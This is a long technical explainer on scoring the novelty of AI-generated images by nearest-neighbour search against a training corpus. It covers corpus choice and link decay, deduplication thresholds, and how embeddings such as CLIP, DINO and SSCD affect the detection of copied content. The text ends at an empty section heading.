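# Measuring the novelty of generated images by nearest-neighbour search in a training corpus

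## What the score compares and the terms it needs

Nearest-neighbour novelty scoring estimates how new a computer-generated image is by measuring its distance from the most similar images in a large collection, usually the image generator's training set. A large distance counts as evidence of novelty, and a small one is a reason to look for copying.

Suppose someone gives a text-to-image model, a program that turns a written description into a picture, the prompt "mountain lake, canvas wall art print". The model returns a living room with a sofa, a pale wall and a painting of a lake above the sofa. The picture as a whole may be new, in that nobody has ever photographed this room with this painting in it. But the sofa could be copied in every detail from a shop's photograph in the training data, and nobody can tell by looking at the generated picture alone.

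Copying is possible because of how these models learn. Developers gather pictures from the web along with text that describes them, often the short "alt-text" that web pages attach to an image. Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives. *The Prompt Artists* (Chang, Druga and colleagues, 2023) describes how a program adds noise to each picture until only noise is left, and the model learns to reverse the process with the text as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and a user's prompt. The training set can be much smaller than the web collection behind it. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) cut 2.9 billion image-text pairs to 103.8 million by filtering and removing duplicates, replaced the captions with machine-written ones, and trained a model on that set alone. A diffusion model that performed its training task perfectly could produce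 only its training images, which is the starting point of *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026); real models make new pictures because they perform the task imperfectly.

Scoring the living room takes five steps.

1. **Embed the corpus.** A neural network turns every picture in the reference corpus into a list of numbers, the picture's embedding. The reference corpus is the set of images to search, which may be the training set, a part of it or a stand-in for it.
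2. **Store the embeddings** in an index, a data structure for searching them.
3. **Embed the generated image** with the same network. The generated image is now the query.
4. **Find its neighbours**, the corpus images whose embeddings lie closest to the query's.
5. **Convert the distances to a novelty score**, a number that is higher when the image is farther from the corpus. The simplest choice is the distance to the single closest image, and there are several others.

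### Distance in two dimensions

Embeddings are useful because developers train the network to place images close together when it should treat them as alike, though what counts as alike varies between networks. A network that gave only two numbers per picture would make each picture a point on graph paper. In an example with invented coordinates, the living room is at (3, 4) and the corpus holds three pictures.

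| Corpus image | Embedding | L2 distance from the query | Cosine similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| B | (6, 8) | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| C | (0, 5) | 3.16 | 0.80 |

L2 distance is the length of the straight line between two points. For A it is √((4 − 3)² + (3 − 4)²) = √2, or about 1.41. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows drawn from the origin to the points. It equals the sum of the products of matching coordinates, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For A that gives (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way.

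The nearest neighbour is the corpus image whose embedding is closest to the query's. In this example, it is A by L2 distance but B by cosine similarity, because B lies in exactly the same direction as the query but twice as far from the origin. The usual remedy is to divide every embedding by its length, which puts all the points on a circle of radius 1. B then coincides with the query, while A is 0.28 away and C is 0.63 away. For embeddings of length 1, the squared L2 distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so both measures give the same ranking. Real embeddings contain more numbers (Aubin and colleagues used embeddings of 512 numbers to find duplicates), but the arithmetic is the same.

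### Three questions in one word

Someone who asks whether the living room is "novel" may want to know any of these:

- Does the picture copy a training image, in whole or in part?
- Is it unlike everything in the corpus?
- Did the developers train the model on the image that it most resembles?

The distance to the nearest neighbour directly measures only how much an image differs from those in one corpus, under one embedding. If that distance is large, nothing in the index closely resembles the living room, as measured by that embedding network.

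Deciding whether the picture is a copy takes further judgement. A small distance identifies a pair worth inspecting, but two photographers can take nearly the same picture of an empty beach without either copying the other. A picture can also contain copied material despite a large distance, because one copied sofa may hardly change an embedding that summarises the whole room.

It is even harder to tell from a nearest-neighbour distance whether the model trained on the matching image, because the searched corpus can contain images that were never used in training. For example, more than 96% of the 2.9 billion raw pairs behind *MONET* were absent from the final training set.

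### Replication, memorisation and style

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) proposed a workable definition of copying in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*. A generated image has replicated content if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, "that appears identically in a training image". They disregard small differences like those produced by data augmentation, in which developers flip, crop or similarly edit training images. They chose objects over whole pictures because objects are more likely to be the subject of intellectual property disputes.

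A generated image of a living room would count as replication if its sofa matched one in a training image, even if the painting above it was original. In a similar case, the researchers put the words "Canvas Wall Art Print" into prompts for Stable Diffusion, an openly released model, and about a fifth of the generated images contained one particular sofa from LAION, the web collection that supplied the model's training images.

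The same researchers also ran a broader search. They generated 9,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from training captions and looked for matches in 12 million of the more than 2 billion training images. About 1.88% of the outputs had a similarity of 0.5 or more to their closest match, a range in which the researchers saw a good deal of copying. None of the outputs matched the image whose caption was used as the prompt. A check that compared each output only with that image would have missed every copy, which is a good reason to search the whole corpus. The percentage describes one model from 2022 and may not hold for current ones.

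Replication occurs in an output, while memorisation is a model's capacity to reproduce a particular training image, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. Somepalli and colleagues point out that a model may retain training data and never generate it by accident. Similarly, the 2026 paper *You Don't Need All That Attention* links verbatim memorisation, which produces near-identical copies, to prompts that repeat the training image's original text. If no user types that text, the copy may never appear. A search over outputs can therefore find replication but can't rule out memorisation.

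Kaiser and Kollmann found traces of training data with a method that doesn't depend on finding copies. They added noise to training images and to images the model had never processed, then measured how well the model restored each kind. It restored the training images better, and the gap was wider with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. They call this "structural memorization", which is broader than the ability to reproduce a particular image.

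Similarity of style is another separate matter. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) defines style as the global characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement, such as its colours, brushwork and composition. A generated harbour scene can use dots like those in a Georges Seurat painting without copying any boat he painted. The 2022 definition of replication leaves style out, partly because judgements of style are subjective and partly because many ordinary photographs have no definite style.

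Measuring style also requires a different embedding. Standard training often teaches a network to ignore changes of colour and blur, so the 2024 team trained theirs without those changes and added images labelled by artist. Using this embedding, they found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 imitated Seurat closely but hardly imitated the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, whose work was reportedly missing from that version's training data.

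### Novelty and diversity

Some papers use "novelty" for a property that can be measured without a corpus. *Evaluation of Text-to-Image Generation from a Creativity Perspective* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares several images that one model generates from the same prompt, and gives the model a higher "Novelty" score the less alike they are. A clearer name for this is diversity. A model that exactly copied a thousand different training images would be highly diverse but not novel, while one that returned the same unprecedented picture every time would be novel but not diverse.

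The "Surprise" measure is closer to novelty against a corpus than the "Novelty" measure, which compares generated images with each other. Surprise compares each generated image with six real photographs that fit the prompt and keeps the highest similarity, which amounts to a nearest-neighbour search in a very small corpus. Both measures also correct for content that the prompt itself demands. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.579 for Novelty and 0.623 for Surprise, while CogView4, a newer model, scored 0.472 and 0.644. CogView4's images were therefore more like each other but farther from the reference photographs. Surprise still can't detect copying from the training set, because it compares each image with only six photographs.

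Researchers who generate crystal structures use clearer terms. *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling* (2025) uses "uniqueness" for differences among a model's own outputs and "novelty" for difference from the training data. The paper includes both because a varied set of crystals may consist entirely of slight variations on known ones.

### Who uses the scores

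Developers use nearest-neighbour searches to check a new model for copying. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to compare generated images with the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The average cosine similarity between a generated image and its nearest training image was 0.850, compared with 0.890 for real photographs kept out of training. Because the generated images were less similar to the training set than unseen photographs were, the result suggests that the typical output is not copied, although a few exact copies could be present without changing the average much.

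*ScoreDial* (2026) instead examines the worst case, the generated image closest to the training images. It tested 50 generated images for each of four subjects (tyres, interiors, food and soap), using a copy-detection embedding, which is trained to match an image with edited copies of itself. It compared the closest generated image for each subject with how close the training images are to one another. All four fell within that range, between the 15th and 74th percentiles. The test is small, and the comparison is lenient for tyres because that training pool contained flipped copies of some of its own images, which makes the pool look unusually close together.

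Both checks need a standard of comparison because a raw distance has no fixed meaning. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) make this point about intellectual property law in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, since patent, copyright and trademark cases all depend on whether a work differs enough from some reference class. They object that a court cannot tell from the distance between two works whether that distance could have arisen by chance. Their alternative is a statistical test that compares a set of outputs with a set of other works. It suits questions about a model's general behaviour, but someone checking a single image of a living room would still have to search the corpus for the sofa.

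Creativity researchers are more interested in unusual images than in copied ones. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, studied 130,882 images from Artbreeder, a site where people remix each other's pictures. They scored an image as novel if its embedding was improbable given images and prompts from other remixing sessions, a measure related to the nearest-neighbour score. They warn that an improbable image may be inventive or just incoherent. The more novel images attracted slightly more likes, which fits the view that they were inventive.

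Other researchers doubt that image embeddings are the right way to measure novelty. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, wanted to study the ideas of 31,076 artists separately from the visual tendencies of their software, so they compared text descriptions of the artworks. They also distinguish ideas that are new to the person from ideas that are new in history. Distance from a corpus indicates historical novelty only to the extent that the corpus represents history. *Estimating Image Creativity* (2026) goes further and treats novelty as a human judgement of how rare an image is in everyday experience. A dragon is novel by that standard, even if a corpus of fantasy art contains thousands of close neighbours.

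Artists have a more personal reason to check. Chang and colleagues interviewed 11 heavy users of text-to-image models, one of whom ran promising pictures through Google's image search because models sometimes memorise their training data. That search covers only what Google has indexed, which may not include the training images. The artists also wanted to know whether their concept was original, but they could only check the picture, and a search of the training corpus would have the same limit.

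## Choosing and preparing the reference corpus

A tester can search any collection of images for close matches to a generated image, but what the result means depends on how that collection relates to the generator's training set. Developers publish some training sets in full, describe others in part and keep many secret.

| What the tester can search | What a small distance suggests | What a large distance suggests |
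|---|---|---|
| The full training set | The picture resembles a training image | No training image is close, under this embedding |
| A known part of the training set | The picture resembles a training image | No image in that part is close |
| Only a public web corpus, because the training set is secret | The picture resembles something on the web | The picture is unlike the web images searched |

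For older models, testers often have only partial knowledge of the training data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) lists Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen as generators whose developers disclosed using subsets of LAION-5B, the largest LAION collection. A close match in LAION-5B is therefore a good candidate for a training image, but the tester still has to find out whether it was in the subset used. A large distance to the nearest match doesn't rule out a closer training image outside the part searched.

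*GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent et al., 2026) notes that developers of frontier models seldom publish their training details. Even developers who release a model's weights may not release the images it was trained on. Testers can still compare such a model's outputs with a public web corpus, but the distance then measures how much an image differs from that corpus rather than from the training data.

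If a company licensed a furniture maker's private photo archive to train its model, and the model copied the sofa from one of those photos, a web search would find nothing similar. The generated living room would then score as highly novel.

### LAION is a list of links

LAION's *Questions, answered* describes the organisation's datasets as "simply indexes to the internet". LAION, a non-profit, took image links and alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It downloaded the images, used CLIP to measure how well each one matched its text, and kept the best-matching pairs. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), this filter discarded about 90% of the pairs, so even LAION-5B is a selective sample of the web. LAION then deleted its copies of the images and published about 5.85 billion links with their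 captions, 2.32 billion of them in English.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) reports that it compared the dataset with lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links. It released the remaining 5.5 billion or so pairs as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024, in two versions. The stricter version, "research-safe", also leaves out most sexually explicit images, about 3% of the original entries. A tester who uses it to check a model trained on LAION-5B will therefore miss copies of explicit images in particular.

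In 2026 LAION was offering the English research-safe part on Hugging Face as a 467 GB download of links and captions, available to anyone who shared contact details and accepted the conditions. LAION lists 2.1 billion rows for this part, one of three research-safe parts. Users must download the images from the original websites, where they may no longer be available. Hugging Face's notice *Access to this dataset has been disabled* directs users from a blocked copy of the original dataset to the new version. LAION's public search website had gone offline by 2025, as Hong and colleagues found, but its code still runs on a user's own computer.

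### How dead links distort a sample

DataComp is another list of links from Common Crawl, and it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) report that by 3 April 2026 they had tried 371.8 million of its links and obtained a file from 76.1% of them. The other 23.9% failed. Of all the links tried, 6.5% failed because the server refused access, 6.4% because there was no file at the address, and 2.9% because the site's domain name no longer worked. These links had all worked once, since DataComp's curators downloaded the images before publishing the list in April 2023.

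For LAION-5B itself, *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports an older figure of about 10% dead links. The two figures come from different lists and download programs, so they can't be used to calculate how fast links die, but a tester starting now should probably plan to lose closer to a quarter of LAION than a tenth.

Missing images can raise a distance-based novelty score but never lower it. If a generated image's nearest neighbour is missing, the next closest image takes its place; otherwise the distance stays the same. The effect would be fairly easy to estimate if links failed at random, but when a site closes or starts blocking download programs, all its images disappear together. The average failure rate therefore doesn't show which kinds of generated image are affected. For example, if a furniture shop has shut its website, living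 rooms copied from its catalogue will look original, while landscapes copied from a large photo-sharing site will still be matched to their sources.

Replacing dead links with newly drawn ones restores the sample's size but not its original mix of sites. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes sampling from Re-LAION until 10,000 working links had been found. That is reasonable for a study that needs ordinary web images, but in a novelty test the sample would represent only the sites that survived. At DataComp's success rate, a tester would have to try about 13.1 million links to get 10 million images, and should report both numbers.

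A working link can also lead to the wrong picture. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) points out that the owner may have replaced the image. In early 2023, as a partial remedy, LAION computed a hash of each image file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. A download with the same hash is the same file, but a different hash could mean that the site replaced the picture or only compressed it again.

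Only 39.6% of the links Oh and colleagues tried gave a usable image. They excluded 34.9% because the image's shorter side was under 256 pixels, which was more than they lost to failed downloads. That limit suited their purpose, but a tester should apply a size limit only if the model's developers did. Otherwise the search will leave out images the model was trained on.

### Training sets published with their images

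Link decay is not a problem when the publisher hosts the images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a collection whose maintainers can keep their own copies because they understand the images to be in the public domain. If an image needs replacing, they may substitute a similar one, so testers should still record which version they searched.

MONET is much larger, with 103.8 million images. Aubin and colleagues host the images with three embeddings of each and ready-made search indexes. The embeddings come from CLIP, DINOv2 (a general-purpose image network) and SSCD (a copy-detection network). The team also trained a model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on MONET alone, so a tester could compare each of that model's outputs with every image in its training set.

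Aubin and colleagues removed duplicates partly to prevent memorisation, but they report no search of the model's outputs for copies of training images. They announce the release of the data but don't mention the model's weights, so an outsider might have to train a similar model before running that search. The phrase "MONET alone" is also not quite accurate, because the model relies on an existing autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, which had already learned from other images.

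GPIC, from Chandrasegaran and colleagues, avoids that complication. It contains 100 million training images from Flickr and Wikimedia, hosted as files. The team has also released a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on them, which works directly on pixels without an autoencoder. GPIC reserves another 1 million images from the same sources for testing. These could serve as a held-out baseline, showing how close real photographs the model has never seen come to the training set. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes further models trained on the full GPIC training set and evaluated against the reserved images.

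The released GPIC model went through the training set only once, so it probably had less opportunity to memorise images than a model that saw each one many times. Its outputs also differ from real photographs much more than real photographs differ from each other. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, its best result was 76.25, compared with 7.44 for 50,000 real images. Some of its outputs may therefore lie far from the corpus because they are malformed.

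### Generated images in the corpus

About 13.8 million of MONET's images, or 13%, are synthetic. Aubin and colleagues made them with three openly released generators: Z-Image (5.9 million), FLUX.1-schnell (4.4 million) and FLUX.2-klein-4B (3.5 million). How to treat them depends on the model being tested.

The synthetic images in MONET belong in the index for the model trained on it, because they are training images too. They deserve extra attention because Aubin and colleagues began training with a mixture that was 75% synthetic, then reduced the share to 50% and 30%. If images were drawn evenly within each group, training initially used each synthetic image about 20 times as often as each real one, and still nearly 3 times as often at 30%. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so copies of synthetic images may be easier to find than copies of real ones.

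A match with a synthetic image doesn't show where the content originally came from. FLUX.1-schnell might have copied a photograph from its own training data, and the MONET model might then have copied FLUX's version. A search of MONET would find FLUX's version but miss the original photograph.

If someone instead tested FLUX.1-schnell against MONET, the corpus would contain millions of that model's own outputs. A new output could lie very close to an old one and get a low novelty score even if the model copied nothing from its training data. Other generators might also score too low if the embedding captures a glossy finish or other traits that generated images share. Real photographs in the held-out baseline wouldn't have those traits, so the comparison would make these generators look less original than they are.

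MONET labels the source of every image, so a tester can exclude the synthetic ones or report scores with and without them. This is harder with images gathered from the web in recent years, because generated images there often carry no label. It is less of a problem with LAION-5B, whose links date from September 2022 or earlier, when image generators were only beginning to spread.

### Finding near-duplicates

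Looking for repeated links takes the least computation of any way to find duplicates, but it misses many copies because the same image can sit at different addresses, as LAION notes about an earlier dataset. Comparing file hashes finds identical files wherever they are, but misses a picture that someone has resized or saved again.

A perceptual hash tolerates such small changes because it describes the picture's coarse pattern of light and dark. Aubin and colleagues used a version that turns the picture grey, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and breaks the pattern into waves, from broad gradients to fine detail. It keeps the 64 numbers for the broadest waves and replaces each with a 1 or a 0, depending on whether it is above their median. Two pictures are probably copies if their codes differ in only a few places. The short codes 10110010 and 10010011, for example, differ in two.

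This method removed about 21.6 million images from MONET's sources. But it can't reliably recognise a flipped or cropped picture, and it sometimes matches unrelated ones. Aubin and colleagues found that pictures of a shoe and a memory card had nearly identical codes because both objects were centred on a white background.

Embeddings handle crops and flips better. For each image, Aubin and colleagues retrieved the 64 nearest neighbours by SSCD embedding, grouped pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, and kept one image from each group. This removed another 5.2 million images. The method also made mistakes, such as giving a similarity of 0.92 to two bar charts that shared a template but showed different data.

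Researchers disagree about the right similarity threshold for identifying near-duplicates. Aubin and colleagues inspected sample pairs and judged those above 0.75 to be consistently near-duplicates. Chandrasegaran and colleagues, who also used SSCD, found that pairs between 0.95 and 0.9625 could still be visibly different photographs. They removed one image from a pair only when the pair scored above 0.9625, with a looser rule for groups of five or more. Their image sources may explain part of the disagreement, since Flickr has many bursts of shots taken moments apart.

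The similarity threshold for removing duplicates matters most when a tester deduplicates a training set that the developers used in full. For embeddings of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.75 corresponds to an L2 distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.75), or about 0.71. With a threshold of 0.75, a generated image that exactly copies a deleted picture could therefore be as far as 0.71 from the version that remained, instead of 0. With a threshold of 0.9625, the distance could be as large as 0.27. Long chains of similar images can make the error larger. MONET and GPIC don't have this problem when the model under test was trained on the cleaned set, because it never saw the deleted pictures.

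*On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster et al., 2023) estimated that about 700 million images in LAION-2B, the English part of the original LAION-5B, were duplicates, or roughly a third of the total. Webster and colleagues compressed the CLIP embeddings so that a computer with 32 GB of memory could search them in several days. Compression shifts every distance slightly, so even an identical copy doesn't appear at distance zero. They therefore measured the distance between each image's embedding and its own compressed version, and flagged neighbours whose distance was within about 1% of that.

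Three runs flagged 625, 640 and 682 million images, with a precision of 91% or 92%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are duplicates, so the largest run would contain about 621 million correct ones. However, the team checked a sample by using the uncompressed CLIP embeddings and a strict threshold, rather than by looking at each pair. They also expected the method to miss some duplicates. The figure of 700 million is best read as a rough estimate.

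A tester can keep the duplicates in a corpus like this and record which images duplicate each other. Later steps need the number of copies of each image, because repeated images are more likely to turn up in a random sample and can take up several of the neighbours used to compute a calibrated distance. The tester can also use these counts to decide where to look for copying. When Webster and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the captions of 100 of the most duplicated images, they found several exact copies that earlier researchers had not reported.

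### Preparing the images and recording what is missing

Corpus images and generated images should go through the same program before embedding. Otherwise, part of the distance between them may come from the preparation. Chandrasegaran and colleagues crop each picture to a central square and shrink it to 256 by 256 pixels with specified software, because popular image libraries give slightly different results for nominally the same resizing method. The tester should also convert every file to one colour standard and put the same background behind transparent areas.

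Cropping can hide a source even when the same program prepares both sets. The average GPIC image is 587 pixels wide and 479 high, and cropping a picture of that shape to a central square removes about 18% of it. The released GPIC model was trained on randomly placed crops, so it could have copied a lamp from the edge of a photograph, where a central crop would remove it. Indexing several crops of each wide picture reduces this risk but makes the index larger.

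Download tools can also alter images. Hong and colleagues report that DataComp's script blurs detected faces unless the user turns this off. If the model was trained on unblurred portraits, an exact copy of one would appear farther from its source than it should.

The tester can catch many of these faults by saving a few corpus images in the same way as the generated ones and searching for them. Each search should return the same image at a distance close to zero. With MONET's ready-made embeddings, the tester can re-embed some of the original images and check that the results match the supplied embeddings.

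The tester should also record what each stage of preparation removed. This record would matter if someone used MONET as a stand-in for another model's training set.

| Stage in building MONET | Images left | What a search of MONET may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size and visual-appeal filters, first removal of duplicates, merging of sources | 121.1 million | Small or unattractive web pictures |
| Safety filters | 118.6 million | Explicit images, and some harmless ones flagged by mistake |
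| Further removal of duplicates | 111.5 million | Edited versions, and different charts with the same template |
| Final size filter, removal of stock-photo sites and watermarks | 103.8 million | Stock photographs |

The last row could matter a great deal in a copyright dispute. Aubin and colleagues removed 2.4 million images that came from stock-photo and similar sites, including 1.4 million from Dreamstime alone. If another model copied a Dreamstime picture, a search of MONET could easily miss the source and give the copy a high novelty score.

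## Choosing the image embedding

If a generated image copies a sofa from a training photograph, the search can still miss that photograph if the embedding network places the two images far apart. Networks differ in which images they place close together because their developers trained them to match different things: images with captions (CLIP), several views of one image (DINO and its successors), or an image with edited copies of itself (SSCD).

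### What CLIP and DINO learn to match

CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Training adjusts both networks on large batches of captioned pictures until each picture's embedding lies closer to its own caption's embedding than to any other caption's in the batch. Two photographs that would both suit the caption "grey sofa in a living room" therefore tend to get similar embeddings, even if the sofas are different models.

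This training never compares one image with another. *ILIAS* (Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić et al., 2025) suggests this as a reason why these networks gained the most in image search from an added final layer trained to compare images.

DINO is trained without captions. Its training program takes several crops from one picture, alters their colours and feeds them to two versions of a network, a student and a teacher. The student learns to produce the same output from a small crop as the teacher does from a large one, while the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. To match a corner of a living room to the whole room, the student has to learn something about which objects and layouts occur together, and the embeddings tend to reflect both. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are larger successors.

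### How SSCD learns to recognise copies

*A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduces SSCD, which was built to help photo-sharing sites recognise banned pictures that someone has edited and uploaded again. In the paper, two images count as copies only if both come from the same two-dimensional source, so two photographs of one sofa taken from different angles are not copies.

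Training repeats these steps:

1. The program takes a batch of 4,096 images and makes two edited copies of each. The edits include flips, crops, colour changes, heavy blur, rotation, JPEG compression, and added text or emoji.
2. The network turns each copy into an embedding of 512 numbers, which the program scales to length 1.
3. The program computes a matching term, which is small when a copy is much more similar to its partner than to anything else in the batch. For copy *i* and partner *j* it is

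   −log [ exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, k)) ],

   where *s* is the cosine similarity divided by 0.05, and the sum runs over every image *k* in the batch except *i* itself.
4. It computes a spreading term, which is small when unrelated images lie far apart. For each image, this is minus the logarithm of the L2 distance to the nearest image in the batch that isn't its copy.
5. It averages both terms over the batch, multiplies the spreading term by 30, adds the two, and adjusts the network to reduce the total.

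The numbers in these examples are invented. If a copy has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.5 to the only other image close to it, the matching term is about 0.002. If the similarity to the partner drops to 0.6, the term rises to 0.127, roughly fifty times as much. The spreading term falls by 0.69 when the distance from an image to its nearest unrelated image grows from 0.1 to 0.2, but only by 0.10 when it grows from 1.0 to 1.1. The spreading term therefore pushes hardest where unrelated images are close together, as photographs of living rooms might be.

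Spreading matters for a novelty score because it makes distances more comparable between subjects. Without it, photographs of two unrelated living rooms might lie closer together than a beach photograph and its edited copy, so no single cut-off would classify both pairs correctly. Pizzi and colleagues measured the effect on DISC2021, a public test with 1 million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 are true copies. Their measure pools the matches for all queries into one ranking, so scores are higher when distances are comparable across queries. Adding the spreading term raised the score from 33.0 to 50.4 out of 100, a larger gain than from any other change they made.

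The same term made the network worse at classifying ImageNet photographs, as one would expect from a method that pushes the embeddings of two different cats apart. When the term's weight was above 40, training became unstable and tended to spread the embeddings evenly without keeping copies together.

About 5% of the edits in the full recipe combine two images, either by blending them or by pasting a rectangle from one into the other. The program treats both sources as matches, so the network is trained on some partial copies. Pizzi and colleagues still warn that it has trouble when the copied part is small, may match different photographs of one landmark, and largely ignores text. For example, Aubin and colleagues found a similarity of 0.91 between two quotation images with the same portrait but different words. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that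 plain textures can also cause false matches.

### Ten networks on ten collections

Somepalli and colleagues compared ten embedding methods on ten image collections before their 2022 search for copies. Five were existing collections, in which the task is to find other pictures of the same or a similar thing, such as a Paris landmark or a species of bird. They made the other five by putting parts of real photographs into new pictures. For one, they kept half of each photograph, cut along the diagonal, and used a diffusion model to fill in the other half. For another, they cut out an object or its background, applied edits such as flips, blur and colour changes, and pasted it into a different photograph.

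The scores below are mean average precision, which is 100 when every correct image ranks above every wrong one for every query. Swin Transformer is a network trained to label ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Paris landmarks (rParis6k) | Toys and products (INSTRE) | Half filled by a diffusion model | Object or background pasted (MSCOCO Segmix) | Average rank, all ten collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
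| SSCD | 45.75 | 53.54 | 99.91 | 67.04 | 4.2 |
| CLIP | 68.92 | 73.19 | 47.54 | 20.37 | 5.4 |
| DINO, comparing parts | 45.43 | 50.06 | 98.92 | 46.42 | 4.1 |
| Swin Transformer | 72.07 | 68.46 | 40.74 | 24.51 | 4.1 |

SSCD, DINO and Swin had similar average ranks, but Swin did well where the other two did badly, and vice versa. The choice depends on whether the tester wants to measure copying or how unlike the corpus an image is. With SSCD, a generated picture of the Eiffel Tower could score as highly novel even if the corpus held thousands of photographs of the tower, because none of them is its source. With CLIP, the same picture would get a low novelty score, but a half-copied photograph might not stand out from other pictures of similar subjects.

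SSCD's score of 99.91 is probably inflated, because Somepalli and colleagues tested a version trained on ImageNet, which also supplied the photographs for the half-filled pictures. Its 67.04 on pasted objects and backgrounds is a better guide to how well it would detect the copied sofa, since an image generator can also move, resize and recolour what it copies.

### Why one embedding can hide a partial copy

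Somepalli and colleagues give a geometric reason why partial copying is hard to find. Suppose a generated image contains a car stolen from one photograph and a tree stolen from another. A useful embedding would put it very close to both sources. But distances obey the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route is never longer than a detour:

d(car photo, tree photo) ≤ d(car photo, generated image) + d(generated image, tree photo)

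If both distances on the right are 0.3, the two photographs can be at most 0.6 apart. For embeddings of length 1, that means a cosine similarity of at least 0.82, so two photographs with nothing in common would score as near-duplicates.

A network that does keep unrelated photographs apart limits how similar a generated image can be to several of them at once. If the car and tree photographs have a cosine similarity of 0, their embeddings are at right angles. The embedding of a generated image that is equally similar to both can at best lie halfway between them, at 45 degrees to each, which gives a similarity of 0.71. With *n* unrelated sources, the maximum is 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four sources and 0.33 for nine. A picture assembled entirely from copied parts can therefore look more novel the more sources it has. When one source dominates, the others become harder to find. For example, an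 image with a similarity of 0.9 to the car photograph can have a similarity of at most 0.44 to the tree photograph.

Somepalli and colleagues respond with a "split-product" comparison, which divides each embedding into chunks, takes the inner product of each pair of matching chunks, and keeps the highest result. The example below uses invented embeddings with two chunks of two numbers each.

| Image | First chunk | Second chunk |
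|---|---|---|
| Generated image | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Car photograph | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Tree photograph | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The generated image has an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.5 with each photograph. Its split-product with each is 1, because one chunk matches perfectly, while the two photographs still score 0 with each other. Because the split-product takes the maximum over chunks, the comparison does not have to satisfy the triangle inequality.

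For DINO, the chunks are the outputs for small square patches of the picture. A 224 by 224 pixel image, a common input size, has 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide, so the corpus takes far more storage than with one embedding per image. The method also compares only patches in the same position, which could explain part of the drop in DINO's score from 98.92 on half-kept photographs to 46.42 on pasted objects and backgrounds. It isn't clear how much the split-product helped, because the benchmark has no result for DINO with an ordinary comparison. SSCD, which uses one embedding per image, scored higher than DINO on four of the five collections of partial copies.

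Another option is to search with one embedding per image and then compare the best candidates in detail. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026) describes a system that first cut 1 million images to 400 candidates per query, which kept 91.3% of the true sources. A second network compared the candidates and cut them to 10, which kept 90.1% of all true sources. Most of the losses came in the first step, and no later comparison can recover a source that the first embedding missed.

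### Networks disagree about the nearest image

The choice of network changes which image the search returns as well as the measured distance to it. Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, measured the first effect with real photographs. They used nine networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, to find each photograph's nearest match in a separate set, then counted how many networks returned the same match. Five or more returned the same match for only 35,142 ImageNet photographs, or 3.43%.

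The supplement to *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* reports that nine embedding networks all picked different matches for almost 40% of the images. CLIP and DINOv2 picked the same match 11% of the time, and the two networks that agreed most often did so 15% of the time.

These figures overstate the problem somewhat. One of the nine networks was untrained, with random weights, and was included for comparison. Two others (BYOL and data2vec) rarely agreed with any other network, so a majority of five had to come almost entirely from the remaining six. Most ImageNet photographs also have many reasonable matches and no true copy in the collection. In an example where a near-duplicate existed, most of the networks found it. The disagreement is therefore more worrying for a measure of unlikeness than for a search for copies. Even for a measure of unlikeness, two networks could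 pick different neighbours and still rank the same generated images as most novel.

The examples in the supplement show what the networks respond to. For one photograph of a woman, CLIP returned a woman of similar appearance, while DINOv2 returned one standing in front of a board. The untrained network matched a roughly triangular dog on a white background with a child on a beach. *MaskBit* (Weber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar difference from a check of its image generator for copying. For generated images of a parrot and a space rocket, a standard measure of perceptual similarity found training images with closely matching colours, while a comparison of the generator's internal codes put less weight on colour.

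The distance formula can also matter if the tester doesn't scale embeddings to length 1. In one test by Dombrowski and colleagues, data2vec with cosine distance returned 73% of the searched images as the nearest match for at least one query. With L2 distance, this fell to 41% as a smaller group of images kept recurring. DINOv2 stayed at about 67% with either distance.

### What newer networks add

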